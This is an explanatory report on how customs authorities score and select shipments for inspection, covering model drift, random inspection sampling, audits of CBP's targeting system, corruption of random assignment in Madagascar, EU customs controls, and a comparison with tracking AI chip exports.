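One way to explain a model's prediction is to show the features that contributed most to it. For a used Toyota declared at $16,863, the DATE model gave a fraud probability of 98% and highlighted the high value and the very low ratio of tax to value. Customs experts at the WCO who reviewed the case also found its value per unit suspiciously low. The model gave another used Toyota, with a normal tax ratio, a probability of 0.01%. *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data* (2025) similarly calculates how much each feature contributed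 to each prediction, and finds that unusual prices were the most important predictors.

Such explanations give an officer somewhere to start. If the main reason is a low price, she can compare it with the invoice and recent sales. But the explanations show how the model reached its score, not that the importer did anything wrong. Two well-chosen examples of cars are also too few to show that the highlighted features will make sense to officers in most cases.

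Customs authorities can also reply, as DHS did about ATS, that a person makes the final decision. Just Security questions how much protection this offers, because people tend to defer to automated outputs. CBP's policy could strengthen that tendency, since officers must give specific reasons to waive the examination of a high-scoring shipment, which makes overruling the score more work than agreeing with it. Asking officers to also record a reason for keeping a hold would make the effort more equal, but it would take time on every case.

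### Drift

A model can also become less accurate as trade changes, which statisticians call drift. A new tariff may make a different kind of fraud profitable, or smugglers may move to another port. In the Nigerian data, the fraud rate fell from 3.94% in the training period to 2.24% in the test year. After such a fall, a model could still rank declarations correctly, but its fraud probabilities would tend to be too high.

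Rules also become outdated. Geourjon and colleagues describe West African systems whose rules officials seldom updated, which gave fraudsters time to adapt. Senegal's test addressed this by recalibrating the score every quarter on data from the latest four quarters. Analysts can also write a rule for a new threat while the model still lacks examples of it. CBP reviews its weight set after two consecutive quarters below target, which would also be a reasonable trigger for retraining a model.

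All of this depends on inspection results reaching the people who maintain the system. In Senegal, results were supposed to update the risk profiles of an older scoring system run by the private inspection company Cotecna, but that data exchange did not take place. Kim and colleagues found that DATE improved quickly with up to about two years of training data and more slowly after that. An authority that suspects rapid change could therefore discard its oldest records without losing much accuracy.

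Retraining also has a weakness if officers examine only the shipments that the model already flags as suspicious. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) explains that investigators can observe fraud only in the cases they investigate, so a model may keep learning about familiar frauds and miss new ones. The usual remedy is to inspect some shipments at random.

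## Why do customs authorities also inspect at random?

Customs authorities have outcomes, or "labels", only for the shipments they chose to examine, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. Random inspections, which Article 7.4 of the Trade Facilitation Agreement expressly allows, help to fill this gap. They also show how common violations are overall, and they create some risk for a smuggler who has learned how to get a low score.

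### How a score comes to confirm itself

Suppose a port receives 10,000 shipments a month, 2,000 by route A and 8,000 by route B, and can examine 200 of them. Past records show violations in 4% of shipments on route A and 0.5% on route B.

1. The score ranks route A higher, so officers carry out all 200 examinations there and find about 8 violations a month.
2. Smugglers notice this and change routes. The true violation rate falls to 2% on route A and rises to 3% on route B.
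3. Officers now find about 4 violations a month on route A. They examine nothing on route B, so the records still show a rate of 0.5% there.
4. Analysts retrain the score on the new results. Its estimate for route A falls to 2%, but that is still four times the recorded rate for route B, so officers keep examining route A.

Route B now carries about 240 violations a month, and officers find none of them. The score still appears to work, because the hit rate on route A is well above the recorded rate elsewhere. Retraining more often wouldn't help, since every new batch of results also comes from route A.

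If officers instead chose 20 of the 200 shipments at random, about 16 a month would come from route B, or 96 in six months. At a true rate of 3%, they would expect to find about 3 violations. If the rate were still 0.5%, the chance of finding 3 or more would be about 1%, so finding 3 would give analysts good reason to stop trusting the old figure.

A random sample also lets customs authorities estimate the true positive rate, which depends on violations that nobody found. Suppose a score flags 2,000 of 100,000 shipments, and officers find 100 violations among them. They also examine 1,000 of the other 98,000 at random and find 2. That suggests about 196 violations among the unflagged shipments, so the score caught roughly a third of the total (100 of 296). The estimate is very rough, because two finds in 1,000 are compatible with about 24 to 700 missed violations, which would put the true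 positive rate between 12% and 81%.

### The Compliance Measurement Program

In February 2004, GAO recommended that CBP set up a random sampling programme that officers could not waive. CBP could then compare the random results with those from ATS to improve its targeting rules. The 2004 report contains sensitive information and isn't public, but GAO summarised its recommendations in the 2012 audit.

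The ban on waivers matters because waivers would bring selective labels back. If officers could skip a random examination when they recognised the importer, the sample would contain too many unfamiliar companies. If busy ports could skip their share, customs would learn little about those ports from the sample.

CBP already had a suitable programme, Compliance Measurement, which selects shipments at random from the entries that importers file. CBP's *Compliance Measurement (CM) Program Overview* (2008) dates the programme to 1995 and links it to the Customs Modernization Act, which requires an annual report on how well imports comply with trade law. GAO reviewed the method and concluded that it produced a statistically valid sample.

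The sample is stratified. CBP divides imports into groups based on factors such as security risk, workload and past compliance, samples each group and then weights the results. This lets CBP check enough shipments in a small but risky group without distorting the overall rate.

Suppose new importers file 1,000 of 100,000 entries. CBP samples 300 entries from new importers and finds 12 violations (4%), then samples 300 from established importers and finds 3 (1%). The raw rate is 15 in 600, or 2.5%, but new importers make up half the sample and only a hundredth of the entries. The weighted rate is:

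0.01 × 4% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.03%

CBP could not compare random results with targeted ones until it had the CERTS database, which it introduced in March 2008 and had fully implemented by May. The DHS inspector general had recommended in July 2005 that CBP use examination results to refine its rules, and in August 2007 asked for systematic procedures to extract those results. CBP had also hired a consulting firm in 2005 and 2006 to examine, among other things, whether ATS chose shipments better than random sampling did.

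The published compliance rates are old. Based on random sampling, CBP reported that 98.9% of imports in fiscal year 2010 were "materially compliant" with American trade laws. It also expected its revised estimate of the revenue gap to be about 1%. STR Trade Report's *CBP Reports Decline in Compliance, Supply Chain Security Measures* gives a rate of 96.46% for fiscal year 2012, below the goal of 98%. CBP blamed the decline on importers misclassifying goods. The two rates may not be comparable, because the article doesn't mention material compliance or explain how CBP measured the 2012 rate. The 2008 overview is also too old to show how the programme works today.

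These rates cover all kinds of breaches of trade law, including wrong tariff codes, so they can't show how many containers hold smuggled goods, which could be a tiny part of the total. A sample designed to measure smuggling would need its own definition of a violation and an examination that can detect one.

Newer systems also use random selection. In slides for a 2025 meeting of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, a forum of Pacific economies, the Korea Customs Service lists random selection, rules and AI data mining as parts of its risk management.

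### How many random checks are enough

The number of checks an authority needs depends on how rare the violation is. If v is the true violation rate and officers check n shipments at random, the chance that they find nothing is:

P(no finds) = (1 − v)ⁿ

If the violation rate were 1%, the chance of finding no violations in 300 random checks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it would be smaller still at higher rates. Officers who find nothing in 300 checks can therefore put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, so 3,000 clean checks would put the rate below about 0.1%.

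The same formula gives the chance of finding at least one violation. At a true rate of 0.5%, 300 checks have a 78% chance.

| True violation rate | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

The total number of shipments hardly affects how informative a random sample is, as long as the sample is a small part of that total. Three hundred random checks are about as informative at a port with 100,000 shipments as at one with 10 million. Random sampling therefore takes up a smaller share of a large authority's inspection capacity than of a small one's.

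The calculation assumes that an examination always detects a violation. If officers use a quick scan that detects only half of violations, 300 clean scans put the rate below about 2% instead of 1%. A less thorough check saves time, but the port then needs more checks to reach the same conclusion.

The selection must also be random. Examining every seventh container off a ship, as some American officers did, may work well enough when nobody can predict or control the unloading order, but a smuggler who could influence that order would know which positions to avoid.

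### Experiments with mixed selection

Researchers can test how much random inspection helps only with records from places that inspected nearly everything, as Nigeria did. They have used such records from several African countries to simulate years of trade and see what different inspection strategies would have found.

*Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) uses data from three of these countries, called M, N and T for confidentiality. The largest data set, from country T, covers 4.17 million imports from 2015 to 2019, about 8.2% of them fraudulent. The simulation ran week by week.

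1. The model trained on one month of past declarations.
2. It selected some of the next week's imports for inspection. The inspection rate started at 100% and fell by 10 percentage points a week until it reached 10%.
3. The simulation revealed the results for the selected imports and kept the others hidden.
4. The model trained again with the new results included and moved on to the next week.

One strategy inspected only the imports ranked highest by DATE, the fraud model tested earlier in Nigeria. The mixed strategies used DATE to choose 90% of inspections and kept the other 10% for exploration, which means inspecting imports to gather new information. At the final inspection rate, exploration covered only 1% of all imports. Kim and colleagues tried random exploration and three methods that favoured varied imports for which the model's predictions were uncertain.

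The table shows the extra revenue each strategy found, as a share of what a perfect selection of the same size would have found. The last column uses the best of the three uncertainty methods for each data set.

| Data | No exploration | 10% random | 10% uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country M | 59.6% | 61.5% | 61.8% |
| Country N | 83.2% | 84.0% | 84.6% |
| Country T | 15.6% | 56.7% | 57.7% |
| Synthetic data | 30.3% | 29.1% | 29.2% |

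In country T, targeting without exploration failed as trade patterns changed. From 2017, one group of goods came mainly from a different country. The fully targeted strategy kept inspecting the same 1,392 importers, while the mixed strategy's exploratory checks reached 8,744.

Only about 6% of those exploratory checks found fraud, but they improved DATE's later choices. Of the imports that only the mixed strategy's targeted inspections selected, 36.4% were fraudulent, compared with 5.9% of those that only the fully targeted strategy selected. The latter rate is lower than the average for all the country's imports.

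One importer's record shows how this happened. Between January 2015 and August 2017 he made 59 declarations, eight of them fraudulent, and the simulated system inspected none. An exploratory check then found a fraud worth $71 in unpaid tax. After the model trained on that result, its targeted inspections caught later frauds by the same importer worth $774 and $2,387, while the fully targeted strategy never caught him.

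In country T, inspecting uncertain imports brought in only about one percentage point more revenue than inspecting at random. Kim and colleagues advise customs authorities to begin with a simple method. Simple random checks also let authorities measure the overall violation rate directly, whereas checks on uncertain cases give a biased estimate.

The right share of random inspections varies. *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) added a fourth country, C, and tested random shares from 0% to 100% of inspections in steps of 10 percentage points. Boosted decision trees chose the targeted inspections. The inspection rate was 10% of imports, except in country M, where it was 2%.

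They also tested ADAPT, a method that adjusts the random share over time. It scores drift from 0 to 1 by comparing new declarations with those from the previous four weeks. It then selects a random share within 0.25 of that score, favouring shares that have produced good hit rates before. A score of 0.3, for example, allows shares from 5% to 55%.

The table gives hit rates in the last six months of each data set, as a percentage of the highest possible hit rate.

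| Country | Best random share | Hit rate with best share | With no random checks | With ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20% | 29.9% | 26.4% | 29.8% |
| T | 10% | 44.7% | 9.6% | 39.1% |
| M | 0% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 87.0% |
| N | 0% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 85.7% |

Choosing every inspection at random in country T would have scored 10.0%, so by the end the fully targeted system was no better than chance. In country C, full targeting did best until 2018, when drift increased and choosing 20% of inspections at random did better. An authority that relied on a test from 2017 would have chosen the wrong strategy for the following years.

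ADAPT helped most with new importers, for whom a model has no history. In country T, it secured 13.2% of the possible revenue from this group, compared with 1.1% for full targeting. But it did worse than full targeting overall in countries M and N, where trade was more stable.

The two experiments gave slightly different results for country M, where 10% exploration helped a little in the first and no exploration was best in the second. They used different models and inspection rates, so the cause isn't certain. One possible reason is that when officers inspect only 2% of imports, each random check replaces a check on a more suspicious import.

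An authority can build chance into the ranking instead of keeping a separate random quota. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* shows that if an insurer always investigates the claims with the highest predicted risk, its model's estimates may fail to approach the truth even as results accumulate. Purely random selection avoids this problem but tends to find little fraud when fraud is rare. As a compromise, the paper proposes making each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted risk.

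Under that method, a claim with a predicted risk of 4% is 40 times as likely to be selected as one with a risk of 0.1%, but the second still has some chance. Because investigators know each claim's chance of selection, they can correct for it when estimating fraud across all claims. A fraud found in a claim that had a 1 in 200 chance would count as about 200 similar claims. The estimate can vary widely if it depends on a few unlikely selections.

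The customs experiments have two main limits. Traders in old records can't react to a new inspection strategy, so the simulations leave out both deterrence and evasion. Fraud was also common in all four countries, at 1.6% to 8.2% of imports. Country T received about 16,000 imports a week, so a 1% random sample would mean 160 checks a week and find about 13 frauds. If only one import in 10,000 were fraudulent, the same sample would find one about every 62 weeks. Random checks would confirm that fraud was rare, but they would give the model almost no examples of fraud to learn from.

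### When a random check deters

Suppose a smuggler gains G if a shipment gets through and loses L if officers catch it, and the chance of being caught is p. The expected result of one attempt is:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is zero or less, so that smuggling doesn't pay on average, when:

p ≥ G / (G + L)

If a shipment would earn a smuggler $100,000 and getting caught would cost $900,000 in lost goods, fines and lost business, customs needs to catch at least 10% of such shipments. If the loss were only $100,000, it would need to catch half. If customs could check only 1%, the loss would have to be 99 times the gain, or $9.9 million.

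The formula shows why a small random share of inspections matters, even though it's rarely enough by itself. Under a purely targeted system, a smuggler who works out how to get a low score faces almost no chance of being examined, so even an enormous penalty has little effect. Kim and colleagues give a similar reason for switching to random exploration when their model becomes unreliable, since some importers may have worked out how it makes its predictions.

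A smuggler's risk of being caught also grows with repeated shipments. At a 1% check rate, officers have a 63% chance of checking at least one of 100 illegal shipments. If one discovery ends the business, the smuggler risks losing the profits from all future shipments as well as from the one caught.

Several things weaken deterrence in practice. A check that misses half of violations halves p. A shell company with no reputation or assets has little to lose beyond the goods, so L is small. The formula also assumes that smugglers know the check rate and care only about average profit, but they may underestimate the rate or smuggle even when they expect to lose money on average. An authority might therefore deter more smugglers by announcing that any shipment may be checked while keeping the selection method secret.

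### Do random checks waste capacity?

Random checks take officers away from more suspicious cargo. Suppose a port carries out 500 examinations a month and switches 50 of them from targeted to random. If those 50 would have had a hit rate of 4% as targeted examinations but have a hit rate of 0.5% as random ones, officers lose 2 finds a month and gain one every four months, a net loss of about 21 a year. Nearly every random check also delays an honest trader.

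Random inspections replace the targeted ones least likely to find a violation, so the port loses fewer hits than its average hit rate would suggest. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, replacing the lowest-ranked tenth of inspections with random ones slightly increased revenue even in countries M and N, where targeting already worked well.

The larger benefit comes later, when the results of random checks improve the score. In country T, that benefit was many times the cost. But Mai and colleagues found that the best policy in countries M and N was to target every inspection, which supports the objection. The case for random checks is therefore strongest where trade or smuggling changes quickly, and a high random share can be wasteful elsewhere.

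An authority can't easily tell which situation it's in without making some random checks. A drift score like ADAPT's helps because it compares declarations, which are available for every import, so the authority can calculate it without inspecting the new shipments. The score would detect a sudden change in the countries that supply a product, but not smugglers who began hiding goods in shipments with ordinary declarations. Always inspecting a small random share of shipments guards against that, and the authority can increase the share when the drift score rises or the hit rate falls.

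### Manipulated random assignment in Madagascar

Random selection works only if nobody can interfere with it. A study of Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, shows how a corrupt customs service can interfere. The random step there was used to choose the inspector for each declaration rather than the shipments to inspect. Many customs services assign inspectors at random, with adjustments for workload, so that a broker (an agent who handles customs formalities for importers) can't arrange to deal with a friendly inspector.

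*Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) analysed records from 2015 to 2018 at a port with about 16 inspectors and 46 regular brokers. A typical broker handled 173 declarations in six months. If these were assigned at random and workloads were equal, each inspector would receive about 11 of them. Chance might raise that to 15 or so, but 40 would be very hard to explain by chance. The study used a more careful version of this comparison that allowed for differences in inspectors' productivity.

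According to the World Bank, inspectors whose assignment broke the random rule handled about 10% of declarations subject to tax between 2015 and 2017. These declarations had more signs of tax evasion than others, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to record fraud. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that the port would have collected 3% more tax without the scheme. In any six-month period, two inspectors accounted for 55% of the losses.

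The researchers did not observe any bribes. They infer that brokers paid IT staff or the port manager to get the inspector they wanted, and shared the saved tax with that inspector. Customs managers responded by suspending the head of the IT department and having an outside organisation assign declarations with its own software. The suspicious pairings then almost disappeared, which would be hard to explain if they had an innocent cause.

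Within a few months the manipulation returned in another form. Customs IT staff could no longer change the outside organisation's choices, but they kept 7.2% of all import declarations from reaching it, apparently by switching off the function that sent them. Excessive pairings of brokers and inspectors reappeared only among these declarations, many of which went to the same inspectors the brokers had favoured before the reform. Chalendard and colleagues published the final version of the study in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2023.

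Someone could interfere with a random sample of shipments by changing which ones the computer selects, or by removing some from the list before it selects any. An auditor can guard against the first by having an outside body make the selection and keep a record of it. To detect the second, the auditor has to compare the list that the outside body received with the full list of arrivals. The auditor could also compare the shipments selected with those that officers examined, to find out whether anyone had waived the checks.

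## How accurate has customs targeting proved when audited?

The best public evidence on the accuracy of the American score is a pair of percentages from 2012, which suggest that a high score was only a weak sign of a threat. They are hard to interpret, however, because of how CBP chose shipments to examine. In the EU, auditors found large differences in which declarations countries select for checks, but they did not measure how often the checks uncovered violations.

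### The rates for 2011–12

GAO's October 2012 audit reported CBP's own assessment of its weight set for national security threats in sea cargo. The assessment covered summer 2011 to spring 2012. Among examined shipments where CBP identified a potential threat, 6.3% had scored high risk and 93.7% had scored medium or low. Among examined shipments where it identified none, 3.6% had scored high risk.

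GAO doesn't give the number of shipments behind either percentage. Suppose CBP examined 100,000 shipments and found potential threats in 1,000 of them.

| | Potential threat | No threat found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 63 | 3,564 | 3,627 |
| Medium or low score | 937 | 95,436 | 96,373 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The hit rate among high-scoring shipments would be 63 in 3,627, or 1.74%. A random choice among the examined shipments would have a hit rate of 1%, so the lift would be about 1.74. The rarer threats are, the closer the lift comes to the ratio of the two published rates:

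lift ≈ 6.3% / 3.6% = 1.75

The odds ratio compares the odds of a high score for shipments with a potential threat and for those without one:

odds ratio = (6.3 / 93.7) / (3.6 / 96.4) ≈ 1.8

Both measures would equal 1 if high scores were equally common in the two groups. In this sample, a threat was somewhat more likely when the score was high. On the points scale where 10 points double the odds, a high score would be worth about 8 points.

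The two rates also imply that only between 3.6% and 6.3% of the examined shipments had scored high, however many threats there were. Officers examined the rest for other reasons, such as their own suspicions or random selection.

Without the underlying numbers, it is also unclear how much of the difference is due to chance. If CBP found only 100 potential threats, 6.3% would be about six shipments, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 13%, and the score might have been no better than chance. With 2,000 potential threats, the interval would be about 5% to 7.5%, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

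### What counted as a threat

CBP had never found a terrorist weapon in a cargo container, so it had no real cases to test the score on. The consulting firm that designed the measures in 2006 instead used "proxy positives", which were shipments with signs of materials or behaviour that the firm believed to be similar to those of a terrorist threat in physical attributes, magnitude and intent. Nobody could check how closely these shipments resembled a real attack.

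The score may therefore be better or worse at detecting a bomb than at detecting the substitute. For example, if most of the substitutes were contraband sent by companies with no links to terrorism, matching shippers against a list of known terrorists would add almost nothing to the measured accuracy, even if that were the rule most likely to stop a real plot.

CBP officials acknowledged the problem. By the time of the audit, working groups were writing a new definition of "national security" and revising the definitions of threats in containers, and they expected to finish by April 2013. The new definitions could change both rates even if the score stayed the same.

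A medium score also counts as a miss in the true positive rate, although CBP policy requires an officer to review every medium-risk shipment. Officers may have reviewed some of the 93.7% because of a medium score. GAO doesn't report how many scored medium and how many low.

### The shipments nobody examined

Officers generally had to examine high-risk shipments but could choose which others to examine. If they chose well, the lower-scored shipments they examined were more likely to contain threats than the ones they let through. The published rates would then compare high-scoring cargo with cargo that officers already found suspicious, making the score look worse than it was.

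This effect could be large. Suppose the 100,000 examined shipments came from 2 million arrivals, and officers examined every shipment that scored high. The 1.9 million unexamined shipments would all have scored medium or low. The table shows two possibilities for them.

| Threat rate among unexamined shipments | Threats in all arrivals | Lift of a high score | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
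| 0.1% | 2,900 | 12 | 2.2% |
| 0.97% | 19,473 | 1.8 | 0.3% |

In the top row, the lower-scored shipments that officers chose were almost ten times as likely to contain a threat as the ones they passed over. A high-scored shipment would then be 12 times as likely to contain a threat as one picked at random from all arrivals (a lift of 12). In the bottom row, officers chose no better than chance, and the lift is 1.8. The published rates are compatible with either case.

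The true positive rate is below 6.3% in both rows, because the score didn't mark any threat in an unexamined shipment as high risk. So the audit may understate the score's lift and still overstate the share of all potential threats that scored high.

Another bias could make the score look more accurate than it is. Officers who know that a container scored high may search it more thoroughly and find things they would have missed in other containers. GAO does not report whether this happened.

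These biases make it unfair to compare the lift of 1.75 with the DATE model's lift of about 41, which came from inspection records covering almost all Nigerian imports.

### How CBP chose the 2011 version

CBP considered five versions of the 2011 weight set. It focused on two because, officials told GAO, these used the new 10+2 data and reflected current information about threats from particular countries. CBP compared versions mainly by estimating how many shipments each would score as high risk, and therefore how many examinations the ports would have to carry out. It had no documents showing that the version it chose was more accurate than the other finalist or the version it replaced.

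Workload is a reasonable constraint, but it can't show which version is better. Suppose two versions each give a high score to 4,000 of the 100,000 shipments in the earlier example. One catches 200 of the 1,000 potential threats and the other catches 60. A comparison based on workload would rate them as equal. GAO recommended that CBP also calculate the expected true and false positive rates for each version before choosing.

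CBP planned to measure both rates every quarter after the launch, but it first did so 18 months later, in summer 2012, and then divided the results into quarters. By then it had already decided to hold a conference on the next update, so the results did not affect the timing. Officials told GAO that staff had not been consistently available for this work since the consulting firm's contract ended in July 2011.

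In the past, CBP updated the weight set when it received new kinds of data or when headquarters judged that officers had given enough feedback. Such feedback can reveal rules that produce obvious false alarms, but it is less likely to reveal rules that miss threats, because officers seldom learn what was in the containers they released.

CBP had also set no target for either rate, so it was unclear whether a true positive rate of 6.3% was low enough to require changes.

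The version in use before 2011 had a true positive rate of about 20% from the end of fiscal year 2009 through fiscal year 2010. The new version's rate was generally below 10%. However, CBP had calculated the two rates by different methods, and GAO concluded that no meaningful comparison was possible, so the figures can't show whether the new version was worse.

### The 2005 peer review and 26,000 mock shipments

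CBP's accuracy measures were a response to earlier criticism. In February 2004 GAO recommended an independent expert review of the targeting system's data and rule weights, and simulated events to test whether the system would detect a threat. The peer review took place in 2005, and the consulting firm delivered its measures in April 2006. They included a "relative performance factor", which measured how much better or worse the system did than random selection. GAO's public account omits both the factor's value and the reviewers' opinion of the weights.

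In 2006, GAO told Congress that CBP still had not put key controls in place to provide reasonable assurance that the system was effective, according to a summary in Domestic Preparedness' *Cargo Container Inspections*. That August, GAO judged the consulting firm's measures good enough to assess the set of weights, but warned CBP to interpret the results cautiously because of gaps in the data.

CBP then built a test environment for simulated cargo. By May 2007 it had tested about 26,000 mock shipments and updated information in the targeting system.

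A mock shipment is an invented record, so testers know in advance whether it represents a threat. If they designed 500 records to represent threats and the system scored 400 of them as high risk, the true positive rate on the test would be 80%. They could calculate this without waiting for a real attack or accounting for shipments that nobody had examined. However, GAO doesn't report how many of the 26,000 mock shipments represented threats or how the system scored them, so the figure shows only the size of the test.

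Tests that use invented records cover only the smuggling methods that testers think of. An analyst who invents a smuggler with a missing address will probably find that the rule for missing addresses works. These tests also leave out the officers who review the score and the equipment that scans the container. A covert test, in which someone ships a harmless imitation of a weapon, could cover the whole process, but each one takes far more effort than inventing a record.

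Record-keeping was another weakness. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Cargo Targeting and Examinations* (2010) reported that CBP tested new rules on real data but didn't document the tests or the changes that followed. CBP responded with a formal process for recording its reasons for changes, but it still could not document the accuracy of the version of the rules it introduced a year later.

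### American audits since 2012

DHS accepted both of GAO's 2012 recommendations, which were to compare the accuracy of different versions before choosing one and to measure performance regularly against a target. DHS expected to finish in April and September 2013, but CBP didn't adopt the necessary procedures until May 2015. GAO now lists both recommendations as implemented, but its status page doesn't give the target or any results, so outsiders can't tell whether accuracy improved.

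For another audit, published in January 2015, GAO analysed data for fiscal years 2009 to 2013 and visited four targeting units to find out what happened to shipments after they scored high. GAO's *Maritime Security* (2016) reports that CBP's data overstated the number of high-risk shipments, and that officers applied some of the criteria for waiving examinations inconsistently and recorded incorrect reasons for waivers. The Washington Examiner's *Border patrol doesn’t screen all high-risk shipments* adds that local officials decided for themselves what counted as a "standard exception" to the examination requirement. In three cases, confusion over who should enter the result left an examined shipment recorded as unexamined.

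Three shipments are too few to matter by themselves, but GAO could not determine how large the overcount was. A true positive rate is only as reliable as the records of which shipments scored high, which ones officers examined and what they found.

A 2004 law requires DHS's inspector general to audit the targeting system every year. These audits have often examined whether officers follow the rules at one place or for one kind of transport. For example, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2015) concluded that the Houston seaport generally complied with CBP's policy but needed to document its waivers better. But a port can follow the policy perfectly and still find few threats if the score selects the wrong shipments.

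For air cargo, GAO estimated that CBP's system selected less than 0.5% of shipments for manual review and that CBP temporarily held 0.0001%, according to FreightWaves' *Audit recommends enhancements for DHS air cargo security programs*. CBP attributed these low rates to the large share of cargo from known, high-volume shippers. The rates don't show whether the system is accurate, because a system that missed most threats would also produce low rates. In May 2020 the inspector general reported that in fiscal years 2017 and 2018, CBP had not always stopped airlines from carrying shipments it had already judged high risk.

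The inspector general has also criticised CBP's work on international mail. According to HSToday, officers had difficulty targeting mail and examining the packages identified as potential threats, and CBP did not evaluate whether its screening was effective.

Scanning equipment also affects accuracy figures, because a scan that misses contraband adds a false "no threat found" to the records. One recent audit is the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CBP's detection capabilities at U.S. ports of entry risk missing contraband* (2025). *CBP Dinged on Port of Entry Inspections in OIG Report*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes an inspector general's finding that CBP had not fully or effectively deployed its large X-ray and gamma-ray systems.

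Missing records also make it hard to judge whether CBP is right to trust members of the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism, whose shipments are more likely to receive low risk scores. In an audit using data for fiscal years 2020 to 2024, GAO found that CBP had incomplete data on security incidents involving members and investigated those incidents inconsistently. If CBP doesn't record a member's smuggling incident, analysts may continue to treat membership as a stronger sign of safety than it is. CBP has since planned to check a random sample of incident records every quarter, according to GAO.

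In January 2025 GAO concluded that DHS had not fully assessed the effectiveness of its approach to securing ships and sea cargo. GAO addressed all its recommendations to the Coast Guard, asking it to develop measurable goals with its partners. None concerned the accuracy of CBP's score.

No newer pair of true and false positive rates for sea cargo appears to be public. The 2012 figures describe a weight set that CBP introduced more than 15 years ago and planned to update within months of the audit, so they do not show how well the system performs now.

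### Uneven controls in the EU

The main European evidence is *Customs controls* (2021), a report by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor. It examines how customs authorities select imports to check for unpaid duty, which is separate from the security analysis in ICS2. The auditors visited customs authorities in five unnamed member states between October 2019 and January 2020, and sent a questionnaire to all 27. They did not assess the quality or results of the checks, so the report gives no hit rate.

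Auditors found that in 2019 some member states checked less than 1% of standard import declarations before releasing the goods, while others checked more than 60%. These figures include document-only checks and security checks. Some variation would be reasonable even under identical rules, because countries import different goods from different traders.

Differences in how countries treated the same goods are harder to justify. The auditors compared the five countries' rules for a group of products that importers often undervalued, all from one country of origin. One country ignored consignments below 1,000 kg, and another ignored those below 50 kg. Two set no weight limit, but their officers often cancelled the checks that the computer recommended. An importer could therefore avoid a check on a 500 kg consignment by sending it through a different country.

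Across the five countries, officers overrode, or cancelled, between 1.6% and 60% of recommended checks. Some countries allowed overrides only in circumstances defined in advance, while others let officers justify each case. A high override rate could mean that officers were correcting a poor system or ignoring a good one. The audit did not cover the results of the checks, which would help to distinguish the two.

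The rate of random selection also varied, from 0.0067% to 0.5% of the remaining declarations. An approved trader was 74 times as likely to face a random check in one country as in another. A country would need 300 random checks with no violations to conclude that its violation rate was below about 1%. That would take 60,000 declarations at the higher selection rate and about 4.5 million at the lower one.

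Some declarations never went through automated risk analysis. Certain importers may file a simplified declaration and supply the remaining details later. Simplified declarations made up between 25% and 95% of the total in the five countries visited, and two of those countries analysed neither the simplified declarations nor the later details. In one country, the auditors studied four types of goods and found that the declared values of two were systematically lower on simplified declarations. For one product, about two-thirds of the simplified declarations had values low enough to warrant a check. Low values do not prove fraud, but the system could not have flagged any of these declarations.

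The European Commission calculated that the United Kingdom's inadequate measures against undervalued textiles and shoes had led to potential losses of €2.7 billion in duty between November 2011 and October 2017. The auditors argued that the EU's financial rules discourage checks, because a country may have to cover unpaid duty that it finds but can't recover, and may face no consequences if it never looks. The Commission disagreed, replying that countries can be liable for losses caused by a failure to check.

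The EU had adopted common criteria for financial risks in 2018 to reduce these differences. But 17 of the 27 member states said the criteria would not lead to significant changes, and the five countries the auditors visited had mostly matched their existing risk profiles to the new criteria. The auditors visited while the accompanying guidance was still under discussion or newly approved, so their findings describe an early stage.

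The auditors recommended stricter rules on overrides and random selection by 2022, and a central EU function to analyse the main financial risks by 2023. The Commission accepted both recommendations, subject to member states' support. The EU Customs Authority it proposed in May 2023 would do this kind of central analysis, but the proposal alone doesn't show that national practices have become more consistent.

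A later audit suggests that simplified procedures are still a weak point. The European Court of Auditors found that they didn't protect well enough against value added tax fraud on imports, according to The Brussels Times' *EU auditors*. The auditors also found serious shortcomings in member states' controls and too little cooperation across borders, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe*.

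## How does a chip-tracking alert differ from a customs declaration?

A customs declaration is a trader's statement about goods that usually haven't crossed the border yet, while a chip-tracking alert concerns goods that may have crossed it months or years ago. Most differences between them affect only the design of the ranking, but two are more serious. An alert usually comes too late to stop the move that triggered it, and location data can't reveal who is using a chip over the internet.

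### Matching the data

Each of the three classes of customs data has a counterpart for chips.

| Customs data | Chip counterpart | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Export filing and serial numbers | Shows what left, not what is on site now |
| Trader | Buyer and data centre operator | Several resellers may separate them from the exporter |
| Routing | Shipping path, then measured delay | Little information from transit and storage |

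The closest equivalent of a manifest is Electronic Export Information, which an exporter files with the US government before shipment. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain that BIS can see these filings, but that its records show total past shipments, not current stock. Suppose the records show 512 GPUs shipped to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and inspectors count 448. The owner may have diverted the other 64, scrapped them or moved them with permission.

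Investigators also need serial numbers to link a shipment to the chip that raised an alert. BIS's November 2026 rule requires monthly reports on advanced chips sent to American-owned companies in Malaysia and four other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the reports' contents, including the product, quantity, destination and parties, but does not list serial numbers. IAPS describes a central registry that could fill this gap by recording each chip's identifier, purchaser and place of deployment.

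Trader data should also cover more than one company. A chip may pass from NVIDIA to a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the buyer, who may then place it in a data centre that another company operates. A score should therefore include the records of both the buyer and the data centre operator. Otherwise, a new shell company could benefit from the reputation of the data centre that houses its servers.

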